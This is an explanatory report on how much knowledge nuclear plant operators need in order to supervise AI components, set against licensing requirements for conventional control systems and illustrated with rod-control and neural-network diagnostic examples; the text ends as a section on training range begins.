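# What operators need to know to supervise AI components in nuclear plants

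## Nuclear operators, automation and AI components

Nuclear power plants run largely under automatic control, while a small crew monitors the plant from a control room and steps in when something goes wrong. The crew's members, called operators, are qualified to manipulate the reactor's controls, usually after long training and an examination on how the plant's systems work and fail. (The industry also calls the company that runs a plant an operator, but "utility" is clearer.) For decades, nearly every automatic system that operators supervised followed rules that engineers had written in advance and that operators could learn.

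Utilities and laboratories are now adding AI components, which are parts of a plant system that learned their behavior from data, such as neural networks and language models. Nobody wrote down the rules these components follow, so instructors cannot teach those rules in the old way. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked, together with the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), how much an operator needs to know to supervise such a component. The three regulators left the question open.

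### The crew and its work

At a US plant with one reactor, NRC rules require at least two operators and two senior operators on shift while the reactor is running. A senior operator can do everything an operator does and also directs others who handle the controls. One operator stays at the controls at all times, watching the panels and adjusting the reactor as needed. The second often looks after the turbine and the electrical systems. One senior operator, typically called the control room supervisor, stays in the room with them and assigns the work. In an emergency, the supervisor reads the procedure aloud, and the operators carry out each step and report back. The other senior operator is generally the shift manager, who commands the whole plant and decides whether to declare an emergency.

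The shift technical advisor, an engineer or a senior operator with engineering training, does not operate the controls but checks whether the crew's interpretation of events fits the physics of the plant. The NRC created this role after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a crew cut back emergency cooling water because one instrument made the reactor's cooling system look too full. Outside the control room, field operators without NRC licenses walk the plant, turn valves by hand and read local gauges. Qualification rules vary by country. Canada's regulator certifies individuals, much as the NRC licenses them, while in Britain the company that holds the site license authorizes its own staff.

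Operators spend most of a shift monitoring the plant, which includes watching for ordinary faults such as a failed instrument. In a pressurized water reactor, a large heat exchanger called a steam generator boils water to make steam for the turbine. An automatic controller holds the water level inside it by opening and closing a feedwater valve, and several separate instruments, or channels, measure that level. If the channel feeding the controller fails and its reading sinks from 50 percent to 20 while the others still read 50, the controller opens the valve and the real level starts to climb.

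An operator scanning the panel sees that one channel reads differently from the others. Comparing channels this way is called a channel check, and crews also do it on a schedule, typically once a shift. The flow meters show more water going in than steam coming out, which confirms that the channel is wrong. The operator tells the supervisor, switches the valve from automatic to manual and restores the level. The supervisor opens the procedure for a failed instrument, the crew selects a good channel, and once the level is steady the operator returns the valve to automatic.

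If the level has risen or fallen too far before anyone notices, the operator trips the reactor. A switch releases the control rods, which drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel keeps producing heat, several percent of full power at first, which the crew still has to remove. A trip is the safe choice, but it stops the plant generating electricity and places demands on safety equipment, so crews don't trip the reactor whenever they see something they don't understand.

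All of this depends on whether operators can trust their panels. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC observe that operators learn to rely on their indications because the instruments are dependable and predictable, and because a channel check or an alternate instrument usually reveals a fault.

### Automation and autonomy

The feedwater controller is automation, which CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC define as acting on a specific task according to prescriptive rules set beforehand. Their example is the reactor protection system, which acts by itself when a measurement passes a defined limit. Such equipment, whether analog or digital, is a conventional control system.

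The same paper defines autonomy as a set of capabilities that lets a system respond to situations its designers neither programmed nor anticipated. An autonomous system that includes AI can direct itself enough to compensate for a failure without outside help.

The regulators concede that other definitions exist, and theirs leave a gap between "automatic" and "autonomous". A neural network that stops learning before the utility installs it always gives the same output for the same input, as an automatic device does, but no engineer wrote the rule it follows. It is not necessarily autonomous either, because it may not respond sensibly to a situation its designers didn't anticipate. Many of the AI components that operators might encounter fall between the two categories.

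AI and autonomy are separate properties. The paper notes that engineers may be able to build autonomy without AI, and that much AI only augments a human decision. An operator can check a recommendation before acting on it, but may have less time to catch a system's faults as it takes over more of the deciding. The regulators account for this in a four-region model of autonomy and the consequences of failure.

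### Three kinds of AI component

Some of the AI components under discussion find and summarize documents, others diagnose the condition of equipment, and a few act on the plant.

Document assistants spread through the US fleet in 2026. In August, Atomic Canyon, a California startup, released the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to plants that belong to the industry bodies behind it: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the utilities' own safety organization; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. NIVA launched with two assistants, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). One answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other searches operating experience, the industry's shared record of past events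 and problems, by meaning and context as well as by keyword. The search models were trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors at 12 plants, was among the early users in a six-month pilot.

Atomic Canyon had already announced in November 2024 that a related product was being installed at California's Diablo Canyon plant. *Nuclear power for AI, AI for nuclear power*, published in Communications of the ACM, identifies the main technique there as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. The utility hoped to cut search times from hours to seconds.

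US nuclear plants have been quick to adopt AI tools. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October 2026 report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which found that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted. Nuclearn, a second startup, counts more than 65 US partners.

These numbers are weak evidence about control rooms, though. IEEE Spectrum describes filing paperwork with the government and finding out how a plant solved a past problem, which sounds more like work for engineering and licensing staff than for the crew on shift. The magazine adds that humans supervise both companies' language models, which "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". In 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, rules out AI making operating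 decisions in either the short or the long term, citing regulation and risk. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), he says the aim is to help workers do more and never to replace them.

A document assistant can influence operations even when a human makes every decision. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of EPRI slides for an NRC symposium, describes a troubleshooting assistant meant to provide AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions. NIVA's developers are still working on this assistant, with a pilot planned for late 2026. An operator who follows such a plan is relying partly on a model's output when acting on the plant. The slides carry a warning that every screenshot in them represents unverified output, and a plan on the operator's screen would also be unverified until somebody checked it.

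Diagnostic aids use readings from the plant's instruments rather than its documents. Utilities have for years run simple ones that learn the normal readings of a pump or turbine and flag departures from them, often for specialists in a monitoring center far from the control room. A newer tool, PRO-AID from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, monitors a plant in real time and looks for the cause when something seems wrong. Human Progress' *Nuclear power is back and now AI can help manage the reactors* quotes a news report saying that a language model then explains the problem to the staff. PRO-AID also uses automated reasoning, which derives conclusions by logic, but the language model is more clearly an AI component.

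Argonne tried the system at a test facility for parts of sodium-cooled reactors, where it diagnosed a faulty sensor and explained the fault to the operators. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports the engineers' conclusion that the system can be trusted in complex systems. One faulty sensor is weak evidence for that conclusion. The test does not show how well the explanations would work with several faults at once, or if the system misdiagnosed a fault.

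Regulators have also been preparing for this kind of tool. Experts convened by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed a mock safety case for a test subject, AI that monitors a plant in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). A safety case is the argument that a utility would make to show that the system is acceptably safe.

Controllers move equipment in the plant. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) announced a test on PUR1, a small reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. In the first stage, an ordinary digital control loop adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho without AI. The team then added a reinforcement learning model, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score, running in software that simulates the reactor's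 physics. The system calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to Indiana through a cloud service in Virginia. It held power steady and smoothed out small fluctuations, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could override the remote commands throughout the test.

The Purdue test did use AI, but it was modest. Power Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets ‘Unprecedented’ NRC License* says PUR1 is rated at 12 kilowatts of heat and usually runs at 1 kilowatt; a large power reactor produces around 3 million kilowatts. The laboratory calls the second stage "autonomous", but in the regulators' sense an autonomous controller must cope with something its designers had not anticipated, and holding an undisturbed reactor at steady power does not test that. The announcement also gives no figures comparing the learned controller with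 the ordinary loop, so it is hard to say what the learning added.

China's plans are broader and less far along. ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, is a reactor concept in which a particle accelerator supplies neutrons to a core that cannot sustain a chain reaction alone. The Institute of Modern Physics, the Chinese Academy of Sciences institute behind the project, presented a road map called "AI for ADANES" in Shanghai in July 2026. The institute's *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) describes five layers: a common data infrastructure, models of the physics, control of the physical system, coordination among AI agents, and continuous evolution. The project's technical director, He Yuan, presents the combination of data, physics models and expert knowledge as a way to reconcile opaque AI with the industry's safety requirements.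 The facility meant to verify ADANES is still under construction, so operators do not yet have any ADANES AI components to supervise.

A US Energy Department scientist presented a vision of nuclear power shaped by AI at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* characterized the presentation as a case for replacing humans in power plants. The presentation did not describe a working plant.

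### The question the regulators asked

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC come to operator knowledge by way of trust. They worry about two opposite mistakes. An operator may distrust an AI system and second-guess everything it does, or may trust it completely and stop checking, in which case the operator is no longer an effective backup. To find a suitable level of trust between those extremes, the paper recommends attention to six matters, and "the level of system knowledge required of the human" heads the list. The others are:

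- how people monitor the AI's performance;
- how the AI monitors itself;
- how either of them recognizes that a human needs to intervene;
- how the handover of control between them takes place;
- when, and by what steps, a human who has taken control can give it back.

For the steam generator, a crew can answer most of these easily. Operators compare channels, notice the mismatch, switch to manual, and return to automatic when the level is steady. They can do this because they know how the controller responds to a level signal, and therefore how it will respond to a false one. The regulators note that reactor operators can memorize a logic circuit and readily see when it malfunctions, whereas many AI systems give users little information about how they get from input to output. Without such knowledge, the later items on the list also become harder, because an operator who does not know what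 a component should be doing will have trouble noticing when it does something else.

The paper suggests that training may need to cover how to identify AI failures, how to take control from the AI or correct it, and how to restore it afterwards. It also mentions the knowledge needed to understand the system's operations and the AI's capabilities, but it does not say how much knowledge is enough. Its disclaimer states that the document represents neither requirements nor guidance, and that any future rules would go through each agency's usual process.

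The NRC has separately reviewed its regulations and more than 500 of its regulatory guides. Its October 2024 report found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, with some areas where clarification or more guidance might help. Searches for this material may need to include "SI" or "super intelligence", which the NRC's web pages mostly use instead of "AI" as of November 2026. The new term covers ordinary machine learning and text analysis, and does not indicate how capable a system is.

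### Three kinds of knowledge, and four views

People who disagree about how much "system knowledge" an operator needs often mean different things by the term. Suppose a utility replaced the steam generator's level controller with a neural network.

Knowledge of mechanism is knowing how a system turns its inputs into its output. For the network, this would include which measurements it takes in and how they combine to set the valve's position.

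Knowledge of limits means knowing when operators can rely on a system, when it tends to err and what its errors look like. An operator might know that the network's training data included few startups, that it performs poorly at low power, and that the first sign of trouble is a valve that keeps swinging back and forth.

Plant knowledge covers the reactor's physics, equipment and procedures, but not any AI components. For instance, when the turbine suddenly draws more steam, pressure in the steam generator drops, bubbles in the water expand, and the measured level rises for a while even though the generator is losing water. An operator who knows this can tell that a feedwater valve closing in response to the rise is worsening the loss, whether or not an AI is controlling the valve.

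With a conventional control system, the first two kinds of knowledge come more or less together, because someone who has learned the logic can work out where the system will fail. With a trained model, a person can have one without the other. An operator who has watched a network for a year may predict its mistakes fairly well without knowing its structure, and an engineer who understands that structure in detail may be unable to predict the next mistake.

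Four views about what operators need follow from this. They can coexist in one plant, but they put the weight in different places.

One view is that operators should learn how an AI component works much as they learn a conventional control system, in enough detail to reason about failures they haven't been shown. A second view is that training should focus on when to rely on the component and what its errors look like, and leave the internals to engineers. A third is that displays and explanations should show operators what the AI is doing, why, and what it will do next, when they need to know it. A fourth is that the plant's designers should surround the AI with simpler systems and physical limits, so that its failures stay tolerable even if no operator understands the AI.

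## What operators must know about a conventional control system

Operators would have to learn a lot about an AI component if they learned it the way they learn a conventional control system. In the United States, operators must know about control systems to be licensed under Part 55 of the NRC's regulations. The NRC's catalogs break that knowledge into separate statements, and for the rod control system of one reactor design they list 112, not counting practical abilities.

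### What the license examination covers

The written examination for operators samples 14 topics listed in the NRC's *§ 55.41 Written examination*. The seventh is how the plant's control and safety systems are built and what they do, including their instruments, "signals, interlocks, failure modes, and automatic and manual features". An interlock is a built-in rule that blocks or forces an action under set conditions. A failure mode is a way equipment can fail, such as a valve sticking open or a signal dropping to zero.

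Applicants also study other topics related to control, including the equipment that controls reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away) and how and why the plant behaves as it does at steady power and during changes. The rest of the list includes reactor theory, thermodynamics, emergency systems, procedures and radiation protection. The examination covers only a sample of the list, so applicants have to prepare for all of it.

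Senior operators must know the same 14 topics and seven more, listed in *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987) in the eCFR, the continuously updated online text of the regulations. The seven include the conditions in the plant's license, the technical specifications (the plant's binding operating limits) and the reasons for them, the procedures for getting a design change approved, and the choice of procedure in normal and emergency situations. None of the seven requires more detail about how control equipment works, so a senior operator needs to know more than an operator about limits and decisions but roughly the same amount about interlocks.

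The operating test has 13 items and is conducted partly on a walk through the plant and usually partly in a simulator. Applicants operate the controls between shutdown and power, identify and respond to alarms, explain the significance of instrument readings, and work as part of a crew. They must show that they understand the actions and can perform them. Before applying, trainees must have carried out at least five significant control manipulations that affect reactivity or power, on the plant or a suitable simulator.

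The license that follows covers only one facility and only the controls that the license specifies. For a reactor, "controls" here means apparatus whose manipulation directly affects reactivity or power level.

### From the rule to an examination question

The phrase "failure modes" is too broad to write an examination from. Utilities may write the examinations for their own applicants, subject to NRC approval, and both utilities and the NRC follow the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* to develop, run and grade them. They take the content from knowledge and abilities (K/A) catalogs. *Knowledge and Abilities Catalog for Nuclear Power Plant Operators* (Tindell and Cushing, 2020) covers pressurized water reactors in general. In 2021, the NRC published a separate catalog under the same title for the AP1000, a Westinghouse design that relies on gravity and natural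 circulation for emergency cooling.

The AP1000 catalog groups plant systems under nine safety functions, such as controlling reactivity and removing heat from the core. For each system, it sorts what operators should know into six categories (K1 to K6) and what they should be able to do into four (A1 to A4). Each knowledge or ability (K/A) statement has an importance rating, which is the average of respondents' ratings on a scale from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (essential).

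| Category | What it covers | Example from rod control, with rating |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Physical and logical links to other systems | Reactor trip system, 4.0 |
| K2 | Power supplies | Control power for the reactor trip breakers, 3.8 |
| K3 | What a fault in this system does to others | Effect on the rod position indication system, 3.7 |
| K4 | Design features and interlocks | Limits on how far rods may be inserted, 4.0 |
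| K5 | Operational implications, cause and effect | Effect of rod position on shutdown margin, 4.0 |
| K6 | What faults and plant conditions do to this system | Dropped control rod, 3.8 |
| A1 | Predicting and monitoring measurements | Average coolant temperature, 3.9 |
| A2 | Predicting the effects of a fault and using procedures to deal with it | Dropped control rod, 3.6 for operators and 4.1 for senior operators |
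| A3 | Monitoring automatic operation | Automatic rod motion, 3.9 |
| A4 | Operating and monitoring by hand | Diluting boron in the coolant (from a related system), 4.0 |

Examiners generally leave out anything rated below 2.5. Knowledge of the link between rod control and the feedwater system is rated 2.3, below that cutoff, while knowledge of how rod control trips the reactor is rated 4.5.

The catalog requires only limited knowledge of mechanism. Operators learn what signals go into a control system, what rule acts on them, what the interlocks prevent and what happens when a part fails. The most detailed rod control statements cover the order in which a rod's electromagnets switch on, an item rated only 2.9, and none require operators to read the software. The catalog also keeps the use of setpoints, the exact values at which equipment acts, to a minimum. Engineers and technicians handle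 the details below this level. When people use conventional training as the standard for AI, the fair comparison is therefore with a working model of the logic, at about the level of a good block diagram.

### A worked example: control rods in the AP1000

Control rods absorb neutrons, so pulling them out of the core adds reactivity and pushing them in removes it. The AP1000's digital rod control system moves them in groups called banks. The M banks mainly keep the coolant at the right temperature, while the axial offset bank evens out power between the top and bottom of the core.

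Each rod hangs from an electromagnetic drive mechanism with two sets of grippers and a lifting coil. To raise a rod, the system closes the movable grippers, opens the stationary ones and energizes the lifting coil, which pulls the rod up one small step. The stationary grippers then take hold again, and the movable ones let go and return for the next step. The grippers need power to hold on, so a reactor trip works by cutting the power, which drops the rods. This is why operators learn the power supplies.

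At high power the system works much like a thermostat with a target that changes. It calculates a reference temperature from the turbine's load and compares this with the measured average temperature of the coolant. The rods step out if the coolant is too cool and step in if it is too warm. They move faster when the gap is large and stay put when it is small. A further signal, the power mismatch, compares changes in turbine load with changes in nuclear power, so that the rods can start moving before the temperature drifts far.

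Suppose an operator raises the turbine's load. The reference temperature rises (K/A rating 3.7), the coolant is now too cool by comparison, and the M banks should step outward until the two temperatures match again. The operator can predict which way the rods should move and roughly when they should stop, and monitors their speed and direction (rated 3.9) to check. If the rods step inward, or keep moving after the temperatures match, something is wrong.

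An operator can also work out things that nobody has taught directly. When the M banks reach their insertion limit, an interlock called C-17 (3.6) blocks withdrawal of the axial offset bank. Withdrawing it would add reactivity and warm the coolant, and the controller would respond by inserting the M banks past their limit. An operator who understands this can guess, without looking it up, that C-18 blocks insertion of the axial offset bank when the M banks reach their withdrawal limit.

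Now suppose the reactor is at full power and the load signal reaching the rod controller falls to 80 percent, although the turbine's real output hasn't changed. (Digital controllers often compare several channels and reject one that disagrees, so it might take more than one bad instrument to cause this.) The reference temperature drops, so the controller treats the coolant as too warm and drives the rods in.

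The operator sees the rods going in with no change in load to explain it. The generator is producing as much electricity as before, and the rods keep going in even as the coolant gets cooler. K/A statement 2.1.45 covers using one indication to check another, and has a high rating of 4.3 for both operators and senior operators. This is like a channel check, but the operator compares different kinds of measurement and needs to know how they should be related.

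The operator switches rod control to manual, and the rods should stop. If they do, the fault is probably in the automatic logic or its inputs, and the crew can restore the temperature by hand while following the procedure for a rod control malfunction. If the rods keep moving, the switch cannot isolate the fault, and the crew would normally trip the reactor. The supervisor also checks whether the rods have passed their insertion limits, because rods that are already partly inserted contribute less to a trip. The catalog rates knowledge of this problem 4.2.

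To recognize a dropped rod, operators also need to know that the panel indicates rod position in two ways. The group demand position counts the steps the system has ordered, while the other indication shows the measured position of each rod. When a rod slips from its grippers, the count stays the same but the measured position falls to the bottom. An operator who doesn't know the difference could mistake the disagreement for an instrument fault.

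Operators also need to understand the controller here, because a dropped rod cools the coolant and the controller responds by pulling other rods out. This can restore total power but leave it badly distributed across the core. The crew cannot simply lift the dropped rod straight back, because fission products that absorb neutrons build up differently around it while it is down. A K/A statement also covers how this affects recovery (3.7).

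### When the digital displays fail

The NRC's AP1000 catalog already covers malfunctions of digital equipment. Besides individual systems, it includes "abnormal plant evolutions", which are degraded conditions that harm a safety function without leading directly to the emergency procedures. Entry A-321 is a malfunction of the data display and processing system, the computers that provide much of what the crew sees. Entry A-336 is a malfunction of the protection and safety monitoring system, which trips the reactor and starts emergency equipment.

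The catalog treats such malfunctions like a leak or a failed pump. For each one, its standard categories cover the systems involved, what the event implies for operations, the reason for each crew action, what the crew must operate or monitor, and which measurements it must evaluate. For a display failure, the crew must know which readings have become unreliable, which separate instruments still work, and when a screen that looks normal may have stopped updating.

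Operators may also have to answer more general questions, such as how to respond when the alarm panels fail, which the catalog rates at 3.6 for operators and 4.0 for senior operators. It rates using integrated control systems to run plant equipment at 4.0 for operators and 3.3 for senior operators, presumably because operators are the ones who work the controls. Tindell and Cushing's 2020 revision of the general catalog also added integrated control systems to its list of plant systems.

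### What makes this knowledge attainable

The logic of a conventional control system is fixed, written down and short enough to follow. A person can therefore apply the rod controller's rule to a case that no instructor has covered and get the right answer without running the machine. Repeatability alone would not be enough for this, since a neural network that has stopped learning is repeatable too.

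Engineers can also list most of the ways the system fails. Category K6 for rod control has 27 entries, including a stuck or dropped rod, a failed position indicator, a failed trip breaker and alarms from the cabinets that house the logic. Each has a characteristic effect that instructors can teach and examiners can test. The list comes partly from experience, and the catalog marks dropped and misaligned rods as drawn from past operation.

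Operators can check the system against instruments that do not depend on it. If the rod controller and its only temperature display used the same faulty signal, even perfect knowledge of the controller's logic would not reveal the fault.

The simulator lets operators see failures they may never encounter in the plant. Part 55 requires a plant-referenced simulator to respond as the plant would to operators' actions and to normal, transient and accident conditions. When trainees use it for their required control manipulations, its model of the core must match the plant's most recent fuel load. The utility must keep testing the simulator throughout its life and correct any discrepancies. An instructor can therefore fail a signal, watch the crew respond, and be fairly confident that the real controller would have behaved as the simulated one did.

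Utilities connect this knowledge to the job through a systems approach to training. They analyze the work, set learning objectives based on it, teach to those objectives, test whether trainees have met them, and revise the course based on how people perform back on shift. Examiners draw on the same job analysis, along with the plant's safety report, system manuals, procedures and reports of past events. This approach works as long as someone can predict what the system will do.

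### Where the knowledge has run out

Conventional systems have still sometimes surprised crews and engineers. In one of the clearest cases, the analog integrated control system at Rancho Seco, a California plant, lost its internal power in December 1985. The system coordinated the reactor, the feedwater and the turbine. Several valves moved to a half-open position, the reactor tripped, and the steam generators drew off enough heat to lower the coolant temperature rapidly. The crew took 26 minutes to restore the power, which turned out to require closing two switches. NRC investigators concluded that neither the plant's procedures nor its training had compensated for the design's weaknesses. Because the logic was fixed, someone could have worked out the effect of losing power beforehand, but the operators had not learned it.

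Digital equipment adds interactions that are harder to foresee. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in August 2006, the controllers for two large pumps that circulate water through the Unit 3 reactor stopped responding, and both pumps shut down. The utility traced the failure to excessive traffic on the plant's computer network. An operator who knew how the pumps and their speed controls were supposed to work would still have had no reason to suspect the network. The crew tripped the reactor by hand, as procedures required. They needed to know that the reactor should not keep running in that condition, but they didn't need to know why the pumps had stopped.

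In March 2008 an engineer at the Hatch plant in Georgia installed a software update on a computer in the business network. When the computer restarted, it reset data in the plant's control system. Safety equipment treated the missing data as a loss of cooling water, and the reactor tripped. The engineer hadn't known that data synchronized from the business computer to the control system. That an engineer made this mistake is a problem for any plan that leaves understanding the system's internals to engineers.

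Operators can also learn incorrect plant behavior from a simulator. After a trip at River Bend in Louisiana on December 25, 2014, the crew had difficulty controlling the reactor's water level. The NRC found that the simulator they had trained on misrepresented leakage through the feedwater valves and the behavior of a valve controller used after a trip.

Four cases can't show how often this happens, and only Rancho Seco and River Bend involve a gap in what operators had learned about the equipment. The four cases do suggest that the conventional standard describes what operators can know when the analysis, training and simulator are all good. It would be unfair to hold AI components to a standard of understanding that crews usually, but not always, meet with conventional systems. In these cases, though, investigators could find the cause afterwards, and the utility could add it to the training.

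### Canada and the UK

Canadian requirements resemble the American ones in content. Before the CNSC certifies them, reactor operators and shift supervisors must complete training and pass examinations of their plant knowledge and simulator performance. The utilities now run those examinations under the regulator's requirements. Canada is also a useful precedent for digital control because its power reactors, all CANDU designs, have used pairs of digital computers for routine control since the 1970s, with one computer ready to take over from the other. Operators there have supervised software for half a century, although that software follows written rules.

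Britain has no national licensing examination for operators. A standard condition of every nuclear site license requires the company to use "suitably qualified and experienced" people for work that may affect safety, and to appoint duly authorized persons to control and supervise the operations that matter most. The company decides what those people need to know and assesses them, and ONR inspects its arrangements. A British company adding an AI component would therefore have to decide what its operators should know about the component and justify that decision to an inspector. An American utility would at least have an existing catalog to start from, though it would need new entries for the component.

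### What is changing in the United States

The NRC has recently changed how it tests some of this material. Applicants used to take a separate examination on generic fundamentals, which are the reactor theory, thermodynamics and basic component knowledge common to all plants of a type. According to the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), slides from February, those questions are now part of the written examination for the applicant's own site. The agency has also changed how it grades the operating test, so that the weight given to a mistake better reflects its significance for safety. Control systems remain on the examination after both changes.

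Part 55 itself may change. The February slides assigned its revision to a planned rule on reactor licensing, decommissioning and operational oversight. That rule is easy to confuse with the much larger proposal the NRC released on July 1, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would amend eight parts of the regulations but not Part 55. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) summarizes 17 key provisions of the July proposal, and operator licensing is not among them.

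The July proposal could still affect operators indirectly. It would let utilities use numerical risk estimates to show that a change to the plant raises risk only minimally, which is part of the test for making the change without prior NRC approval. The AP1000 catalog rates knowledge of that process at 3.2 for senior operators, so they can expect questions on it. The rating for operators is 2.2, below the usual cutoff.

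The proposal more likely to revise Part 55 came in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reported that it would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff", along with changes to decommissioning and event reporting. Those subjects match the rule the NRC had planned for Part 55. "Flexibility" might mean anything from simpler paperwork to a different examination, so it is too early to say that operators will need to know less about their control systems. The existing requirement on signals, interlocks and failure modes applies unless a final rule changes it.

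## What changes when the component is a trained model

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC contrast logic circuits that operators can memorize with AI systems that show little of their workings. Disclosing those workings would not solve the problem, because an operator given every number inside a neural network still couldn't use those numbers the way they use a logic diagram. A very small network is enough to show why.

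### How a diagnostic network works

A hypothetical network diagnoses water-level problems in a steam generator. It has three inputs: the level channel that feeds the controller, the average of the other level channels, and the feedwater flow minus the steam flow. Software rescales each input so that 0 is normal and 1 is the size of an ordinary fluctuation. The network has three possible outputs: a failed level channel, a feedwater valve stuck open, or normal operation.

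Now the controlling channel fails low. It reads −3, the other channels read 0.5 because the real level has started to climb, and the flow difference is 2. The network processes these readings in four steps.

1. Two internal units each multiply the inputs by a set of learned numbers, called weights, and add up the results with a learned constant. Unit A has weights of −1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 and a constant of −0.5, so its total is 3.0 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 3.5. Unit B has weights of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 and a constant of −0.4, which gives −0.6 + 0.45 + 1.4 − 0.4 = 0.85. A unit with a negative total would pass on zero.
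2. Each possible answer gets a score from the two units, using more learned numbers. "Channel failed" scores 1.2 × 3.5 − 0.5 × 0.85 − 1.0, or about 2.8. "Valve stuck open" scores −0.6 × 3.5 + 1.5 × 0.85 − 0.5, or about −1.3. "Normal" scores −0.8 × 3.5 − 0.9 × 0.85 + 2.0, or about −1.6.
3. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. "Channel failed" gets 97 percent, "valve stuck open" 2 percent and "normal" 1 percent.
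4. The software compares the percentage for each fault with an alarm threshold. If engineers have set the threshold at 90 percent, the operator gets an alarm for a failed channel.

Engineers choose the threshold, but a training program sets the weights. Engineers start with random weights and supply many examples, often from a simulator, each labeled with the right diagnosis. The program compares the network's answers with the labels, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops shrinking.

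This network contains 17 learned numbers, which an operator could memorize. Real networks are much bigger. Researchers often use the Nuclear Power Plant Accident Data (NPPAD), a public collection of simulated accidents with 96 plant measurements and 18 conditions. To tell those conditions apart, a network with a single layer of 50 units would need 5,768 learned numbers, even if it used the readings from only one moment.

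The network's size is less of an obstacle than the lack of a purpose behind each weight. An operator can state the purpose of interlock C-17, and knowing it helps in new situations. The weight of 0.8 in unit A is there only because it reduced errors on the training examples. Unit A resembles a channel check, since its total grows when the controlling channel reads lower than the others. But its total also grows when feedwater flow exceeds steam flow, because the two usually occurred together in the training examples. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) warns that a network may rely on such strong correlations at the expense of the underlying causes, and so miss faults. If engineers retrained the network from a different random start, they would get different weights and possibly different mistakes.

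Some diagnostic tools, called anomaly detectors, learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when readings depart from it by more than a set amount. Developers like this approach because examples of real accidents are scarce, but the alarm doesn't name the fault, so the operator has to find the cause.

### What carries over from conventional systems

The K/A catalogs sort operators' knowledge of a system into standard categories, most of which still apply in part to a trained model.

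| Category | What carries over | What must be replaced | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the component is for and who acts on its output | A general job description gives way to a list of the conditions it learned to recognize | Nothing |
| Connections | Which instruments feed it and where its output goes | The role of each signal gives way to its typical influence in tests | A fixed, stated role for each signal |
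| Design features | Alarm thresholds, limits and interlocks built around the model | The control rule gives way to the training range and test results | A written rule with a reason for each part |
| Effects of failure | What the plant does if the model's computer stops | The list of failure modes gives way to error rates by type of event | A broken part behind most wrong outputs |
| Effects of failed inputs | What a missing or frozen signal looks like on the panel | Tracing a bad signal through the logic gives way to tests with bad signals | A way to work out untested combinations by hand |
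| Ability to predict | What the plant itself should do next | Predicting the output gives way to judging how reliable it is in these conditions | Confident prediction in a case nobody has tried |
| Ability to override | The manual switch and the procedures for using it | "It has broken its rule" gives way to "the plant or another instrument disagrees" | A rule to compare its actions with |

The entries on failure change the most. When a conventional controller misbehaves, the cause is usually a bad sensor, a lost power supply or a design error that someone can find in the logic. A network can give a wrong answer with all its equipment working and all its inputs correct, so no cabinet alarm comes on and technicians have nothing to repair. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC add that there is currently no way to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They also doubt that testing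 alone can give much assurance, because there are so many possible internal states.

Failed inputs are a problem because someone has to test how they affect the model. Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026) did this in *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, using an anomaly detector fitted to NPPAD. The detector is statistical and much simpler than a neural network, but it also learns what is normal from data. It flagged 96.6 percent of readings from simulated accidents. The researchers then shifted sensor readings by half of their normal standard deviation to imitate an attacker who corrupts them slightly. The detector flagged only 1.5 percent of these, barely more than its false-alarm rate. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) reports a better result for a detector of falsified reactor signals, with 93 percent accuracy on falsified data and under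 1 percent false alarms on normal data. However, that detector had difficulty identifying when falsification began unless the readings jumped.

An operator can override a diagnostic aid by disregarding its advice. A trained controller needs a manual switch like any other controller, but the operator has less information for deciding when to use it. In the rod control example, the operator could recognize a fault because the rods were moving in with no change in turbine load, which the rule does not allow. With a learned controller, the operator might not recognize a fault until the plant itself starts to go wrong.

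### The training range

A trained model's training range is the set of plant conditions represented in the data it learned from. The small steam generator network shows what can happen when conditions fall outside that range.

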